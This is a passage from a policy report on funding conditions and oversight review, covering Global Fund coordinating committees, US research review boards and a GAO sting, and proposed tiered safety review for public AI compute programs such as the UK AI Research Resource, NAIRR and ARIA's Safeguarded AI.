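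European public funders face limits that resemble the American ones. Under a regulation that has applied since 2021, the EU can withhold money from a member state if breaches of the rule of law there threaten the EU budget. Hungary and Poland argued that this went beyond the EU's powers. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the regulation in 2022 because it required a genuine link between the breach and the budget, which looks stricter than the American test of purpose. Later that year the EU froze about €6.3 billion for Hungary and stopped new grants to the public-interest trusts that ran many Hungarian universities.

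National constitutions can add other limits. The German constitution protects the freedom of research and teaching, and in 2016 the country's Constitutional Court ruled against a state law that made degree courses depend on accreditation by private agencies. The court accepted that a state could require outside review, but held that the legislature had to set the most important criteria and procedures itself. That law applied to courses whether or not they received a grant. A German funder would probably have more freedom to require review as a condition of a grant, because researchers could decline the grant.

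## Checking that the review is real

Paper compliance means meeting the formal terms of a condition while the review changes nothing. A university can appoint a biosafety board, publish its rules and file minutes of every meeting even if the board approves each experiment without reading the plan. The funding agency would receive much the same documents from a board that did read the plans.

Funding conditions can lead to careless reviews because a funder can easily check whether a board exists, but not how carefully it works. Suppose a careful review of an influenza experiment takes 40 hours of members' time and a careless one takes two, and both end in a signed letter. The researcher wants a quick approval, the university wants the grant and the agency's officials want to spend their budget, so none of them has much reason to complain about a careless review.

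In *Building State Capability* (2017), Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock describe the same problem among governments that receive foreign aid. They call it isomorphic mimicry, by analogy with harmless snakes that have the colors of venomous ones. A government copies the laws and agencies of well-run countries because donors reward the resemblance, whether or not the agencies do anything. Uganda, for example, had anti-corruption laws that an international rating put among the best in the world, but officials often did not apply them. The researchers think the copying can do harm, because a country that appears to have reformed faces less pressure to actually reform. They recommend that governments start with a problem that local people want solved, and judge an institution by whether it solves that problem.

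A body set up in a hurry to satisfy a funder can still become useful, as many of the highway planning groups did. But it is hard for the funder to tell whether this is happening.

### The Global Fund's country committees

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began in January 2002 and pays for health programs in poorer countries, where it has no offices. To apply for money, a country had to form a "country coordinating mechanism", a committee of officials, charities, donors, businesses and people living with the diseases. The committee submits the application, nominates the organization that will receive the money and oversees the spending.

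Countries had less than six weeks to set up a committee before the first application deadline. Between April and July 2003, researchers interviewed 137 people in Mozambique, Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia to find out how the committees were working. All four had formed one in time, with a broad range of members. A Zambian respondent said the country's committee was a response to "the dangling of dollars".

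In Tanzania and Uganda, committee members said they had 48 hours to review draft proposals for the third round of grants. Several people in Uganda described the committee as a group that met for signing ceremonies. A Zambian respondent said the committee had not met since the grant was signed and wondered what it would discuss, since it did not control the money. The Fund was partly to blame because it had not yet sent committee guidelines to countries that had won grants a year earlier.

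Mozambique's committee worked better under the same condition. Members attended regularly and argued openly, which respondents said was because people had aired their views publicly after a dispute over the first application. Charities and other groups there also chose their own representatives, whereas the government chose them in the other three countries. The interviews recorded opinions in only four countries, so they cannot show which difference mattered.

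In 2005 the Fund commissioned a wider survey, which checked the committees' answers against documents. Of 107 committees, 83 replied. The Global Fund reported that 73% met at least two of its five eligibility criteria, but only 2%, or about two committees, met all five. The committees did best on membership, with 71% including people living with or affected by the diseases. Only 23% had a written plan for dealing with conflicts of interest. The committees that did not reply may have been worse. The survey also took place just before the Fund sent out revised guidelines, so its results are a baseline.

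Ten years later, the Fund's inspector general examined documents from 50 committees, visited seven countries and collected more than 800 questionnaires. The resulting audit, Global Fund (2016), rated oversight as weak in most committees. Ninety percent of the 50 had the oversight body the Fund required. But 58% had not shared an oversight report with the Fund and others in their country in the previous six months, and most of those with an oversight body did not adequately discuss problems with the organizations receiving the grants.

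The audit's findings on conflicts of interest are the clearest example of committees complying only on paper. By the time of the audit, 93% of the committees that answered the questionnaire said they had a conflict-of-interest policy. Yet for 48% of the 50 committees, the past year's minutes contained no evidence that anyone had applied the procedures. The 2005 and 2015 figures come from different samples and cannot be compared exactly, but written policies had clearly spread much further than their use.

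The Fund knew about many of these failings. By October 2015 it had assessed 101 committees and found that only nine fully met its requirements, but it kept giving grants to the others. Under the compliance test, the Fund was likely to detect a violation but very unlikely to act on it. Withholding grants would have hurt patients who had no say in how the committees ran their meetings.

The Fund also had trouble measuring quality. Its most common indicator of coordination was the number of meetings held. Its country teams and outside advisers used separate tools to rate governance and oversight, and their ratings differed for 29 of the 40 countries the auditors compared. The same committee could therefore be rated a serious risk with one tool and acceptable with the other.

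The auditors cited a finding that 79% of poorly rated grants improved after their committees received help with oversight. But the figure came from Grant Management Solutions, a US-funded project that provided such help. Grants chosen because they are doing badly also tend to improve somewhat without help, so a fair test would compare them with similar grants whose committees received none.

The condition did change who took part. In a separate 2015 survey, more than 71% of charities and groups representing people at high risk agreed that committees had made enough effort to involve a range of people in applications. The Fund could check membership from a list of names, and the committees had done best on membership from the start. But of the nine countries that the Fund had left, only one still had its committee.

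### Reforms and performance-based funding

In May 2018 the Global Fund's board approved a pilot program to strengthen committees in 18 countries. The Fund's *Country Coordinating Mechanism Evolution* (2020) reports that the committees improved, most of all in oversight. Two of the countries completed only the first assessment. The pilot compared the other 16 with their own earlier scores, so other changes in those years could explain part of the improvement.

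The Fund also tied each committee's funding for running costs to its performance. Under the Global Fund's *Country Coordinating Mechanism Funding* (2019), a committee can lose up to 10% of its yearly budget for each performance target it misses, and up to 5% for each target its staff miss. A committee with $100,000 a year that missed two of its own targets could lose $20,000. Each committee must also spend at least 15% of its funding on involving groups outside government.

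This threat is more believable than a threat to cancel a country's grant, because no patient loses treatment. But it gives committees a reason to make their yearly reports look good, and the 2016 auditors found that nobody independently checked those reports. It can also take money from the committees that most need staff. A funder could avoid this by requiring a failing committee to spend part of its budget on fixing the problem.

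After the pilot, the Fund budgeted $15 million to extend the program to 93 committees between 2020 and 2023. The inspector general's second audit, Global Fund (2023), found that policies and support had improved significantly since 2016, but rated the program partially effective. By November 2022, committees had not hired 29 of the 69 planned oversight officers, who were to help members follow the grants. Nearly four-fifths of the work on involving charities and affected communities had not begun. The pandemic caused much of the delay, but the Fund had also started the program without a plan for measuring its results.

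Some of the pilot's gains had already disappeared. Three of the four pilot countries the auditors sampled had not kept their oversight officer, because money was short. The Fund's rules allowed it to pay for only two staff members per committee, usually an executive secretary and an administrator. Volunteer members cannot easily follow a large grant without an oversight officer. Committees in seven of ten sampled countries struggled to get timely and accurate information about grant recipients' performance.

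The committees liked the program, and 81% of respondents to the auditors' survey called its activities relevant and useful, but this does not show that the committees had become better at oversight. Aidspan, an independent organization that monitors the Fund, doubted that improvements would last without a more realistic and better funded plan. Aidspan's *Global Fund Grants to the Republic of Namibia* reports that auditors found the program's gains had not lasted in Namibia.

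Committees can also escape scrutiny at home. Eswatini's auditor general said his office had last audited the national committee in 2014 and had received no financial statements from it since (Mazibuko, 2025). The Fund separately requires an outside audit of a committee's spending every three years, so the money may still have been checked. But an audit of spending would not show whether the committee had questioned any grants.

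### A fake study and a fake board

American research boards are much older than the Global Fund's committees, and they can stop a study. GAO investigators tested them in 2008 and 2009 by inventing a company, a medical device and a review board, and Kutz (2009) reported the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*.

Investigators sent three commercial boards a plan to test a device that was supposed to help women heal after surgery. The plan was vague, the researcher's medical license was forged, and the device resembled examples that the FDA classed as a significant risk. Two boards asked questions that the investigators lacked the expertise to answer, and a member of one called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board approved the study unanimously, and its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". That board had accepted a false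 claim that the FDA had cleared the device, though it could have checked the claim in a public database.

The result shows that a researcher looking for an easy board could find one. It does not mean that a third of all boards would have approved the study, because the investigators picked boards that asked for less paperwork than others.

The fake board, which had a website, a mailbox and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!", also passed as real. A real company sent it a study involving invasive surgery. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added the board to its public registry, then approved an assurance for the fake company that named the fake board as its reviewer. By then, the written assurance required since 1966 was a form that applicants could complete online and by fax.

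HHS officials replied that they received about 300 registrations and 300 assurances a month and had three people to handle them, or about ten forms per person each working day. They did not check whether the information was true, and did not think more checking would be worthwhile even with more staff. They expected fraud to be discovered when a company applied for federal money. But a company could use the assurance without ever applying. Staff at one of the boards that rejected the fake study said the assurance number had made the company look more credible.

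ProPublica identified the board that approved the study as Coast IRB, in Colorado. The board later closed, and HHS added notices to its own website saying that registration does not mean HHS has evaluated a board's competence.

In 2023 GAO looked at federal oversight of boards again. The HHS office responsible for protecting research subjects aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year, while the FDA had averaged 133 a year. The United States had about 2,300 boards, so at four a year the HHS office would need 575 years to inspect them all. The inspections check whether boards follow the regulations, but a board can follow them and still make poor judgments. Neither agency had assessed how well the boards protect people.

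GAO suggested several ways to find out, including mock studies, surveys and having boards audit each other's decisions. HHS consulted an advisory committee and held public meetings with experts, but adopted no new measures. GAO still closed the recommendation as implemented, because it had asked HHS to examine the options and adopt them "as appropriate". The FDA, by contrast, now plans to inspect independent boards at least every five years, after finding that they reviewed about half the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it inspected.

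### Boards that disagree

If review depended only on a study's merits, competent boards would usually reach similar decisions about the same plan. For *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards*, Goldman and Katz (1982) sent three deliberately flawed plans to boards at large American university medical centers. They found that standards varied between boards and even within the same board.

Green and colleagues (2006) sought approval for a real, low-risk study of care at 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, and recorded what each site's board did. One board exempted the study from review, ten gave it a shortened review, 31 required a full one and one rejected it as too risky. The median approval took 286 days, and the slowest took 798. The team spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals, more than two years of full-time work for one person.

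Boards can legitimately disagree, since they may face different state laws or know that a local clinic is short of staff. But local conditions are unlikely to explain why the same low-risk study was exempt in one place and unacceptable in another, so at least one of those decisions was probably wrong. A funder that relies on many separate boards should expect the outcome of a review to depend partly on where the researcher works.

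### Whether review is worth its cost

Carl Schneider, a law professor, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that research seldom harms anyone, that nobody has shown review boards make it safer, and that people die when useful research is delayed. Zachary Schrag, a historian, objects in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that officials extended rules designed for medical experiments to interviews and surveys with little evidence of a problem there.

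Critics often cite a project in Michigan hospitals in which doctors followed a short checklist that included hand-washing when inserting a tube into a patient's vein. Bloodstream infections fell by as much as two-thirds. In 2007 the federal office for research protections decided that Johns Hopkins University had been wrong to exempt the project from full review, and the research stopped. The office relented in early 2008 after a public outcry.

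Defenders of review can point to another case at the same university. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study. Federal investigators faulted the board for not getting enough information about the chemical's safety. Defenders also reply that nobody can count the accidents that review prevents. Researchers may design safer studies because they expect a board to read the plan, and they are poor judges of risks to other people.

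Much of this dispute depends on how many of the projects under review are dangerous. Suppose review costs $50,000 per project, including delay, and the board stops four out of five dangerous projects. If five projects in 100 are dangerous, the funder and researchers spend $5 million reviewing all 100 to stop four, or $1.25 million for each one stopped. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, stopping each one costs $62.5 million. Paying $1.25 million may be reasonable for experiments on viruses, but $62.5 million would be hard to justify for interviews.

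The federal government has accepted part of the critics' case. The revised Common Rule exempts more surveys, interviews and harmless behavioral experiments, and no longer requires yearly review of most low-risk studies. This seems better than abolishing the boards. It is still unclear how well boards handle dangerous studies, because research on the boards has mostly measured time, cost and consistency, which are easier to study than harm prevented.

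### Measuring a board's work

A funder can learn something from six measures, all of which can mislead.

| Measure | A weak board can look good if | A good board can look bad if |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals changed | It asks for small edits | Researchers fix problems before applying |
| Share rejected | It refuses harmless projects | Researchers no longer submit dangerous plans |
| Median time to decision | Members barely read the plans | It receives unusually difficult cases |
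| Agreement on duplicate reviews | Both boards approve nearly everything | It notices a risk that the other board missed |
| Planted test cases caught | The fakes are crude or someone warns the board | The fakes fall outside its remit |
| Outcomes after approval | Accidents are rare or go unreported | Laboratories ignore its instructions |

Coast IRB shows why counting changed proposals is not enough to tell whether a review is useful. Before approving the fake study, it told the investigators to rewrite the consent form at a fifth-grade reading level. A funder counting changes would have recorded this as a useful review. A better check would be to have an outside expert read a sample of plans before and after review, without knowing which board handled them, and judge whether the changes reduced a real risk. Researchers' own reports of influence, like those in Stanford's survey, are easier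 to collect but less reliable.

A low rejection rate may mean that the proposals are good or that the review is weak. To tell which, the funder needs to know how many projects should have been rejected. It could ask independent experts to review a random sample of the approved ones. It should also count plans that researchers withdrew after the board raised questions, since these never appear as rejections.

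When checking how long decisions take, the funder should look at the slowest tenth as well as the median. A board with a median of 20 days may have kept a few researchers waiting for a year. The funder should also look at very fast decisions. Kutz cites an earlier GAO report, from 1996, which found that some boards spent only a minute or two on each review.

Agreement between boards looks more impressive than it is when both approve most projects. If two boards each approve 90% of projects at random, they will agree 82% of the time (81% where both approve and 1% where both refuse). Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

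*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

If the boards actually agree on 85% of projects, kappa is 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these boards agree mostly because both approve most projects. Even a high kappa would not prove that they were right, because two boards with similar members may overlook the same risk.

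Planted cases are the most direct test, because the funder knows the right answer in advance. One success proves little, since a board that catches only half of dangerous plans would pass a single test half the time, though it would pass five in a row only about 3% of the time. The shared influenza board hears 30 cases a year, so an auditor could plant two a year and have a useful result in under three years. Members should know that tests will occur but not when. The planted cases should be as polished as real applications, since a board that catches an obvious fraud may still miss a subtle danger, but they should leave out details that would help someone make a virus more dangerous.

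Outcomes matter most but take longest to measure. If the influenza board approves 30 projects and none has an accident, the true accident rate could still be nearly 10%, because a rate that high would produce no accidents in 30 projects about one time in 20. In the meantime, inspectors can visit laboratories to check that researchers are following the approved plans, since requiring a better-sealed laboratory makes no difference if the researcher keeps using the old one.

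For the influenza board, two planted cases and three duplicate reviews a year would be a reasonable start. At $10,000 each, the duplicates would add $30,000 to a budget of $300,000. The auditor should work for neither the board nor the officials who award the grants, and should publish the results, as the Global Fund's inspector general does.

The agency should not tie the board's budget to its score on any of these measures. A board paid for changing proposals would demand needless changes, and one paid for speed would stop reading them carefully. The agency should instead decide in advance what happens if the board fails a planted case. For example, the auditor could recheck the board's approvals from the past year, while the Reserve Panel in the specimen clause takes over new cases until the board passes another test.

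## Conditions on public AI grants and public compute

A university that wants a million chip-hours on a public supercomputer has to show that its project is good research and needs the machine, and it usually has to write about ethics too. But the published calls for the main British and American programs don't describe a safety board that must approve a model before anyone trains it.

### The UK AI Research Resource

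The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers and companies time on two public supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, handles most applications together with a government department. The UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered each project between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours. A GPU hour is one hour of use of one GPU, the kind of chip used to train and run most AI models.

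Ethics is one of four criteria in that call, along with fit with the government's research priorities, ambition, and evidence that the work needs more computing. Each applicant reviews up to five other applicants' proposals, and anyone who misses the review deadline is disqualified. Officials then sort the proposals into three tiers and use a partial lottery to choose among the strong ones. The call doesn't describe a separate safety review or state that a poor answer on ethics is enough to rule out a proposal.

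Other routes into AIRR differ mainly in size. UKRI gives first-time users a small "Gateway" allocation after a light check by staff. Larger projects could apply through the "Innovator" route, described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*. According to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, they could also apply to a call for scientific projects, which two independent experts assessed. Sovereign AI, a government program for British AI companies, has its own share of the machines.

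| Route | GPU hours | Check on ethics or safety |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | Staff ask whether anyone has raised concerns about the project's compliance information |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | One criterion on ethics, plus an ethics form that assessors do not score |
| AI for Science | 200,000 to 1 million | One criterion on ethics |
| AI open access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | One criterion on ethics, including how to manage the issues |
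| Sovereign AI | Up to 1 million | Due diligence and a duty to obey the law, but no criterion on safety |

Applicants for larger awards generally face more scrutiny than Gateway users, but mostly over whether they deserve the computing time. Sovereign AI offers some of the largest awards and lists "dual-use systems" among its focus areas, yet its four criteria are strategic relevance, plans for growth, technical quality and need for computing.

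### What users of Isambard-AI agree to

Users of Isambard-AI also accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*. They must run AI "in accordance with any governmental guidance, regulations and/or law" and comply with the EU AI Act where relevant. A project leader who opens accounts for colleagues is responsible for their compliance, which is a form of flow-down. The university can suspend a user, halt a running program or close an account, but the terms do not require users to submit planned training runs to a board.

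The government grant that paid for the supercomputer has an ethical review clause that binds the University of Bristol as the machine's operator but doesn't cover researchers who train models on it. Under the clause, which the university's *Schedule 1* reproduces, ethical issues must go to the relevant body, and "approval must have been granted" before any work that needs approval begins. But the grant defines its project as buying the machine, running it and managing access to it, and "expressly excludes the individual research projects" of the people who use it.

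UKRI's standard terms for research grants similarly require the institution that does the research to obtain any necessary approval. This requirement only matters if some other rule makes approval necessary. Such rules exist for experiments on people and animals, but usually not for training an AI model, so the institution can comply without asking anyone.

Some uses of Isambard-AI need permission. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* requires researchers who study material that could radicalize people to get written permission from a research ethics committee first. Research on mining cryptocurrency needs the center director's approval. A researcher would need the committee's permission to store extremist videos on the machine, but these terms don't require it for training a model to predict which molecules are poisonous.

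The University of Bristol has a procedure for its own staff that could cover such a model. Before applying for time, a researcher fills in an online compliance form. If the result is green, she can go ahead. If it is red, the university's compliance team assesses the project in detail. Any later research outside the approved description needs a new application. Decisions on applications normally take about a week, so this kind of triage need not hold up ordinary projects.

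### American and European programs

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024, with computing and other resources from federal agencies, companies and nonprofits. ALCF, a participating federal computing center, says in *NAIRR Program* that requests received by the 15th will get a decision by the end of the month. Awards last a year. The call includes AI safety among the subjects it encourages, but mentions no safety review for projects on other subjects. Individual suppliers can have their own eligibility rules.

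Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* reported in 2025 that the National AI Research Resource pilot had served more than 400 research teams. The National Science Foundation planned to spend $35 million a year for up to five years on a center to run it. A central office that handles every request would be a convenient place for a shared review body, but it would also give federal officials more influence over what academics study. Brandi Geurkink, who directs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that government-funded computing already needs safeguards to keep researchers independent of government.

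Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions, leaves ethical standards to its members. Harrison's *Terms and conditions of use of Empire AI resources* requires users to keep to standards "consistent with the policies of their member institution(s)", so two member institutions can apply different rules to the same experiment on the same machine.

The European Union runs a network of public supercomputers, with associated "AI factories" that give companies computing time and technical help. Start-ups can get small allocations quickly, while requests for more than 50,000 GPU hours go through a fuller evaluation, mainly of quality, impact and feasibility. Under the EU regulation governing the machines, their use should focus on civilian applications. A project with a Horizon Europe grant also goes through that program's ethics review.

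Under the EU AI Act, European developers of the largest models have legal duties whether they use public or private computers. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it and reduce serious risks. The act exempts models developed and used only for scientific research, and many users of public computers build models of this kind.

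The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also funds safety research. Its Alignment Project opened in 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million each. Specialists in AI risk help choose the projects, so they would probably notice a dangerous plan, but they review applications for merit. A proposal to train a deceptive model in order to study deception could score highly on value to safety, and someone would still have to ask how the team will keep the model contained.

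### ARIA's cancelled organization

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned a much stricter condition in 2025. It offered £18 million to a single non-profit to develop AI that could help prove other AI systems safe for particular jobs, such as running a power grid. ARIA warned in its April funding call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), that the technology could do substantial harm in the wrong hands, so it made the organization's governance a central criterion for the award, alongside technical ability.

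The organization needed a diverse board whose only mission was to make sure decisions on developing and releasing the technology served humanity. It also needed a process for reviewing releases, including papers, commercial licenses and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). ARIA would not let a for-profit company or a university host the work directly, because it didn't expect either to meet its standards for governance and security. Either could instead set up a separate non-profit with its own board.

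When ARIA opened the main competition in June, it allowed applicants up to 40 pages on the organization and 10 on the research. Applicants had to explain how they would choose and replace board members, and how they would prevent a later restructuring from taking the technology out of the non-profit's control. They also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, partly to help the organization become independent of ARIA.

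The board would have served one recipient, so it would not have been a shared body. But ARIA had also planned for a separate group of researchers to look for weaknesses in how the organization decided on releases, which would have been some check on compliance that existed only on paper.

ARIA did not award the £18 million to anyone. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published by ARIA in November 2025, the program's director, David Dalrymple, explained that he had thought he would more likely than not choose no team. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for would soon appear anyway. A colleague suggested stopping the selection at once, and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

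ARIA moved the program toward cybersecurity, where it is now backing eight projects with £22 million. ARIA says its current call for proposals is open to companies and universities, and that an outside team will attack each system the projects build. This testing doesn't cover who controls the systems or decides on their release.

Dalrymple's explanation concerns the value of the research, so the cancellation is not evidence that the governance terms were too demanding. The cancellation also doesn't show whether £18 million would have bought a well-governed organization. The planned board depended entirely on one award, so the plan for it ended when the funder changed its view of the technology, less than eight months after the call. A board that served many grants would still have had other work after losing one.

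### Proposals for stricter conditions

Congress set up a task force to plan the NAIRR, and in 2022 the task force asked for comments on its interim report. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022), then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommended that larger awards of compute receive more review.

Heim and Anderljung argue that training compute is a rough guide to how much an AI model could affect the world. Models tend to perform better when developers train them with more compute, and a more capable model has more uses, both good and bad. The quality of the training data also matters, but there is no agreed way to measure it. A project's stated purpose is an unreliable guide on its own because people can use a model for other purposes. For example, Heim and Anderljung cite a drug-discovery tool that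 could be used to design toxic substances.

Someone with a small award would describe the planned work and sign a code of conduct, and the NAIRR would make spot checks. Large projects would go through an extended review, follow the federal government's framework for managing AI risk, and have a policy on publication and use. They might also need an outside audit or a red-team exercise, in which people try to make the model do harm. Heim and Anderljung suggested setting the thresholds as a fraction of the compute used for the most advanced models. The thresholds would differ by field, because a leading protein-folding model, for example, needs far less compute than a leading language model.

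The task force's final report, in January 2023, instead recommended an ethics advisory board to help the operator develop ways to evaluate proposed research for its effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Users would receive regular training on the same subjects. The report's main recommendations did not make review stricter for larger awards. Such a board might have caught a biased hiring tool, but those criteria are poorly suited to assessing a model that helps someone break into computers.

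*Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, a 2025 Federation of American Scientists policy memo on cash grants, found that no government-wide rule on AI covered grantmaking, and that only a handful of funding notices in a large set of programs stated a standard for AI quality. One result was that officials bought facial recognition cameras with a federal grant meant to protect public housing residents, then used the cameras to watch and evict residents.

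The memo proposes that applicants disclose how they plan to use AI, in more detail if the use is risky, and that the White House budget office add a risk assessment to the Uniform Guidance. Agencies would put AI experts on review panels, share what they learn about applicants, and monitor projects after the award. They could recover money from repeat offenders or bar them. But the memo cites a finding that agencies "almost never withhold federal funds" when recipients break the substantive requirements of a grant, and better monitoring would achieve little if agencies still didn't act on violations.

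Under this proposal, each agency would still review its own applicants. The closest equivalent to a shared body is a pool of technical experts who could advise any agency that asked. This pool could develop into a shared body, since the 26 grantmaking agencies are unlikely to find enough AI specialists for each to have its own review board.

### A worked scheme

This example shows how tiered review might work for a public computing program with 500 projects a year. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (about 40% of the theoretical peak of the chips in Isambard-AI), or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. A training run of 10²³ operations then takes about 69,000 chip-hours, and one of 10²⁵ takes about 6.9 million.

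| Award | Compute | Requirement | Projects | Reviewer-hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 69,000 chip-hours | Under 10²³ FLOP | Declaration | 470 | 0.5 | 235 |
| 69,000 to 6.9 million | 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Panel review | 25 | 20 | 500 |
| Over 6.9 million | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Full evaluation | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Total | | | 500 | | 1,735 |

The declaration is a short form that a staff member checks. The panel review would work much like Stanford's. The full evaluation adds tests of the model itself, such as a red-team exercise.

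The total review work would be about what one person works in a year, spread over many specialists. At $100 an hour, it would cost $173,500, or $347 per project. Sending all 500 projects to the panel would take 10,000 hours. More than half the review time under the scheme goes to the five largest projects, so the total depends heavily on where the top threshold is set.

A top-tier threshold of 10²⁵ operations is too high for Britain's machines. The largest award in the 2026 open access call, 1.4 million GPU hours, allows about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is well below the threshold, yet roughly four-fifths of what Google used in 2022 to train PaLM, then one of the most capable language models. A project would need about 6.9 million GPU hours to reach 10²⁵ operations, and five such projects would take nearly three-quarters of the hours that Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could supply in a year. A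 British scheme might set the top threshold at 10²⁴ operations, or about 690,000 GPU hours.

The panel should see projects only after the merit review, as at Stanford. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU hours. The average request was about 335,000 GPU hours, far above the first threshold. Reviewing 200 applications at 20 hours each would take 4,000 hours, more than twice the yearly load in the table.

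AIRR already has a way to enforce such a scheme. On the Innovator route, UKRI releases the full award only after the project has shown that its plan works, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU hours. A computing center could hold back hours in the same way until the panel approves the project. For the largest projects, it could pause the run partway through while evaluators test the unfinished model.

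### What compute misses

A compute threshold is as easy to apply as a list. Applicants must say how many hours they want, so the center knows a project's tier before the run, and it can meter the hours itself.

The threshold also produces false alarms. A fusion laboratory might spend a million GPU hours on harmless plasma simulations, and its proposal would still go to the panel. This wastes some time but is less worrying than a dangerous project that stays below the threshold.

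Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued for two years, a model that needs 10²³ operations today would need an eighth as many, which would take about 8,700 chip-hours. A Gateway award, which staff check only lightly, would cover it. The center could lower the threshold every year, but then more harmless projects would cross it.

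Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a new purpose, needs very little compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) per token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 290 chip-hours. At $3 an hour, a researcher could rent the chips for less than $900. Because she could easily do this instead of using public compute, a condition on public compute has almost no influence on her.

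Heim and Anderljung predicted this shift in the same comments. They expected academics to work increasingly on large models trained by others, and estimated that one published study of bias in such a model had needed less than $100 of compute. They hoped that developers would keep the strongest models on their own servers, where the NAIRR could control access and watch for misuse. Developers have only partly done this. When ARIA dropped its plans for applications outside cybersecurity, it said that fast progress had disproved the idea that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available.

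A compute threshold can miss research on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. A team could pay a company for access to its model and run a hundred agents on the internet. The company's computers would do the work, so the public center would record no chip-hours. The danger of such a project depends on what the agents can access and very little on how much compute they use.

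### Extra triggers and what they cost

A funder can close some of these gaps by adding questions to the declaration. If the answer to any of them is yes, a specialist looks at the project whatever its size.

| Question | What it catches | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Will you fine-tune a model that official testers consider dangerous, or remove a model's safeguards? | Cheap changes to strong models | Someone must keep the list of models up to date |
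| Will you train on data about making pathogens more harmful or attacking computers? | Small specialist models | Researchers will disagree about borderline data |
| Will AI agents be able to act outside a closed test system? | Agent research, including work on a company's servers | Many harmless agents need the internet |
| Will you publish the weights of a new or modified model? | Releases that nobody can reverse | Delays open research |
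| Have your group's awards in the past year passed the threshold in total? | Large projects split into small ones | Computing centers must share records |

Suppose 60 of the 470 small projects answer yes to at least one question. A specialist spends two hours on each and sends 20 to the panel. That adds 120 hours of screening and 400 hours of panel review, which raises the total by 30% to 2,255 hours. The scheme would then cover fine-tuning and agents.

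Badly worded questions would take far more time. If the form asked only whether a project uses a large language model, applicants for 300 of the small projects might answer yes. Sending all 300 to the panel would take another 6,000 hours, and reviewers with that many files would soon approve most of them without reading them.

Unlike a compute threshold, these questions rely on the researcher's word. Auditors could check a random 5% of the declarations, or about 24 a year, by comparing them with the code and data the project used. At ten hours each, the audits would bring the total to 2,495 hours, or about $500 per project. A researcher who lied would have only a 5% chance of being audited, so the penalty would have to be much larger than the loss of one small award. A ban from all public computing for several years might be enough to deter an academic who depends on it.

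The questions need to cover cash grants as well as awards of computing time, because a grant can pay for rented chips or access to a company's model. Agencies could combine the Federation of American Scientists' proposal with the compute tiers. An agency that already asks applicants to disclose how they will use AI could add the same five questions and send risky cases to the panel that serves the computing center.

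## Conditions on frontier developers that do not need public money

A public computing center's review panel has no leverage over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they buy or rent their own chips. After first-quarter earnings, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans.

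At that rate the four companies spend about $83 million an hour. The $35 million a year that the National Science Foundation set aside to run the NAIRR would cover 25 minutes of that spending. The £225 million (roughly $300 million) that the British government put into Isambard-AI would cover less than four hours. Some of the companies' spending is unrelated to AI, but the gap would still be very large if only a tenth of it went to AI.

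A grant therefore fails the acceptance test. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $1 billion a month after costs. A 45-day review before release would cost it about $1.5 billion, or 750 times the influenza grant. Anyone who wants to impose a condition on the company has to control something it cannot easily buy elsewhere.

### What developers need from others

| What the developer needs | Leverage | Willingness to demand review | Ways around it |
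|---|---|---|---|
| Federal land | Weak, unless it comes with power and fast permits | Biden's administration tried, Trump's stopped | Private land |
| A power connection | Strong where the wait is long | Low, since most officials want data centers built | Another state, or generators on site |
| Licenses to export chips | Strong for data centers abroad | High for security, low for safety review | Build in the United States |
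| Government contracts | Modest | Low | Decline the contract |
| Cloud computing | Strong over developers that rent | Low, since cloud companies profit from them | Another provider, or own data centers |
| AI chips | Strong | Low, since chipmakers want sales | Another supplier, or own designs |
| Investment | Strong while a company needs outside money | Low while investors compete for shares | Another investor |
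| Insurance | Weak without clear liability for harm | Mixed | Go without |

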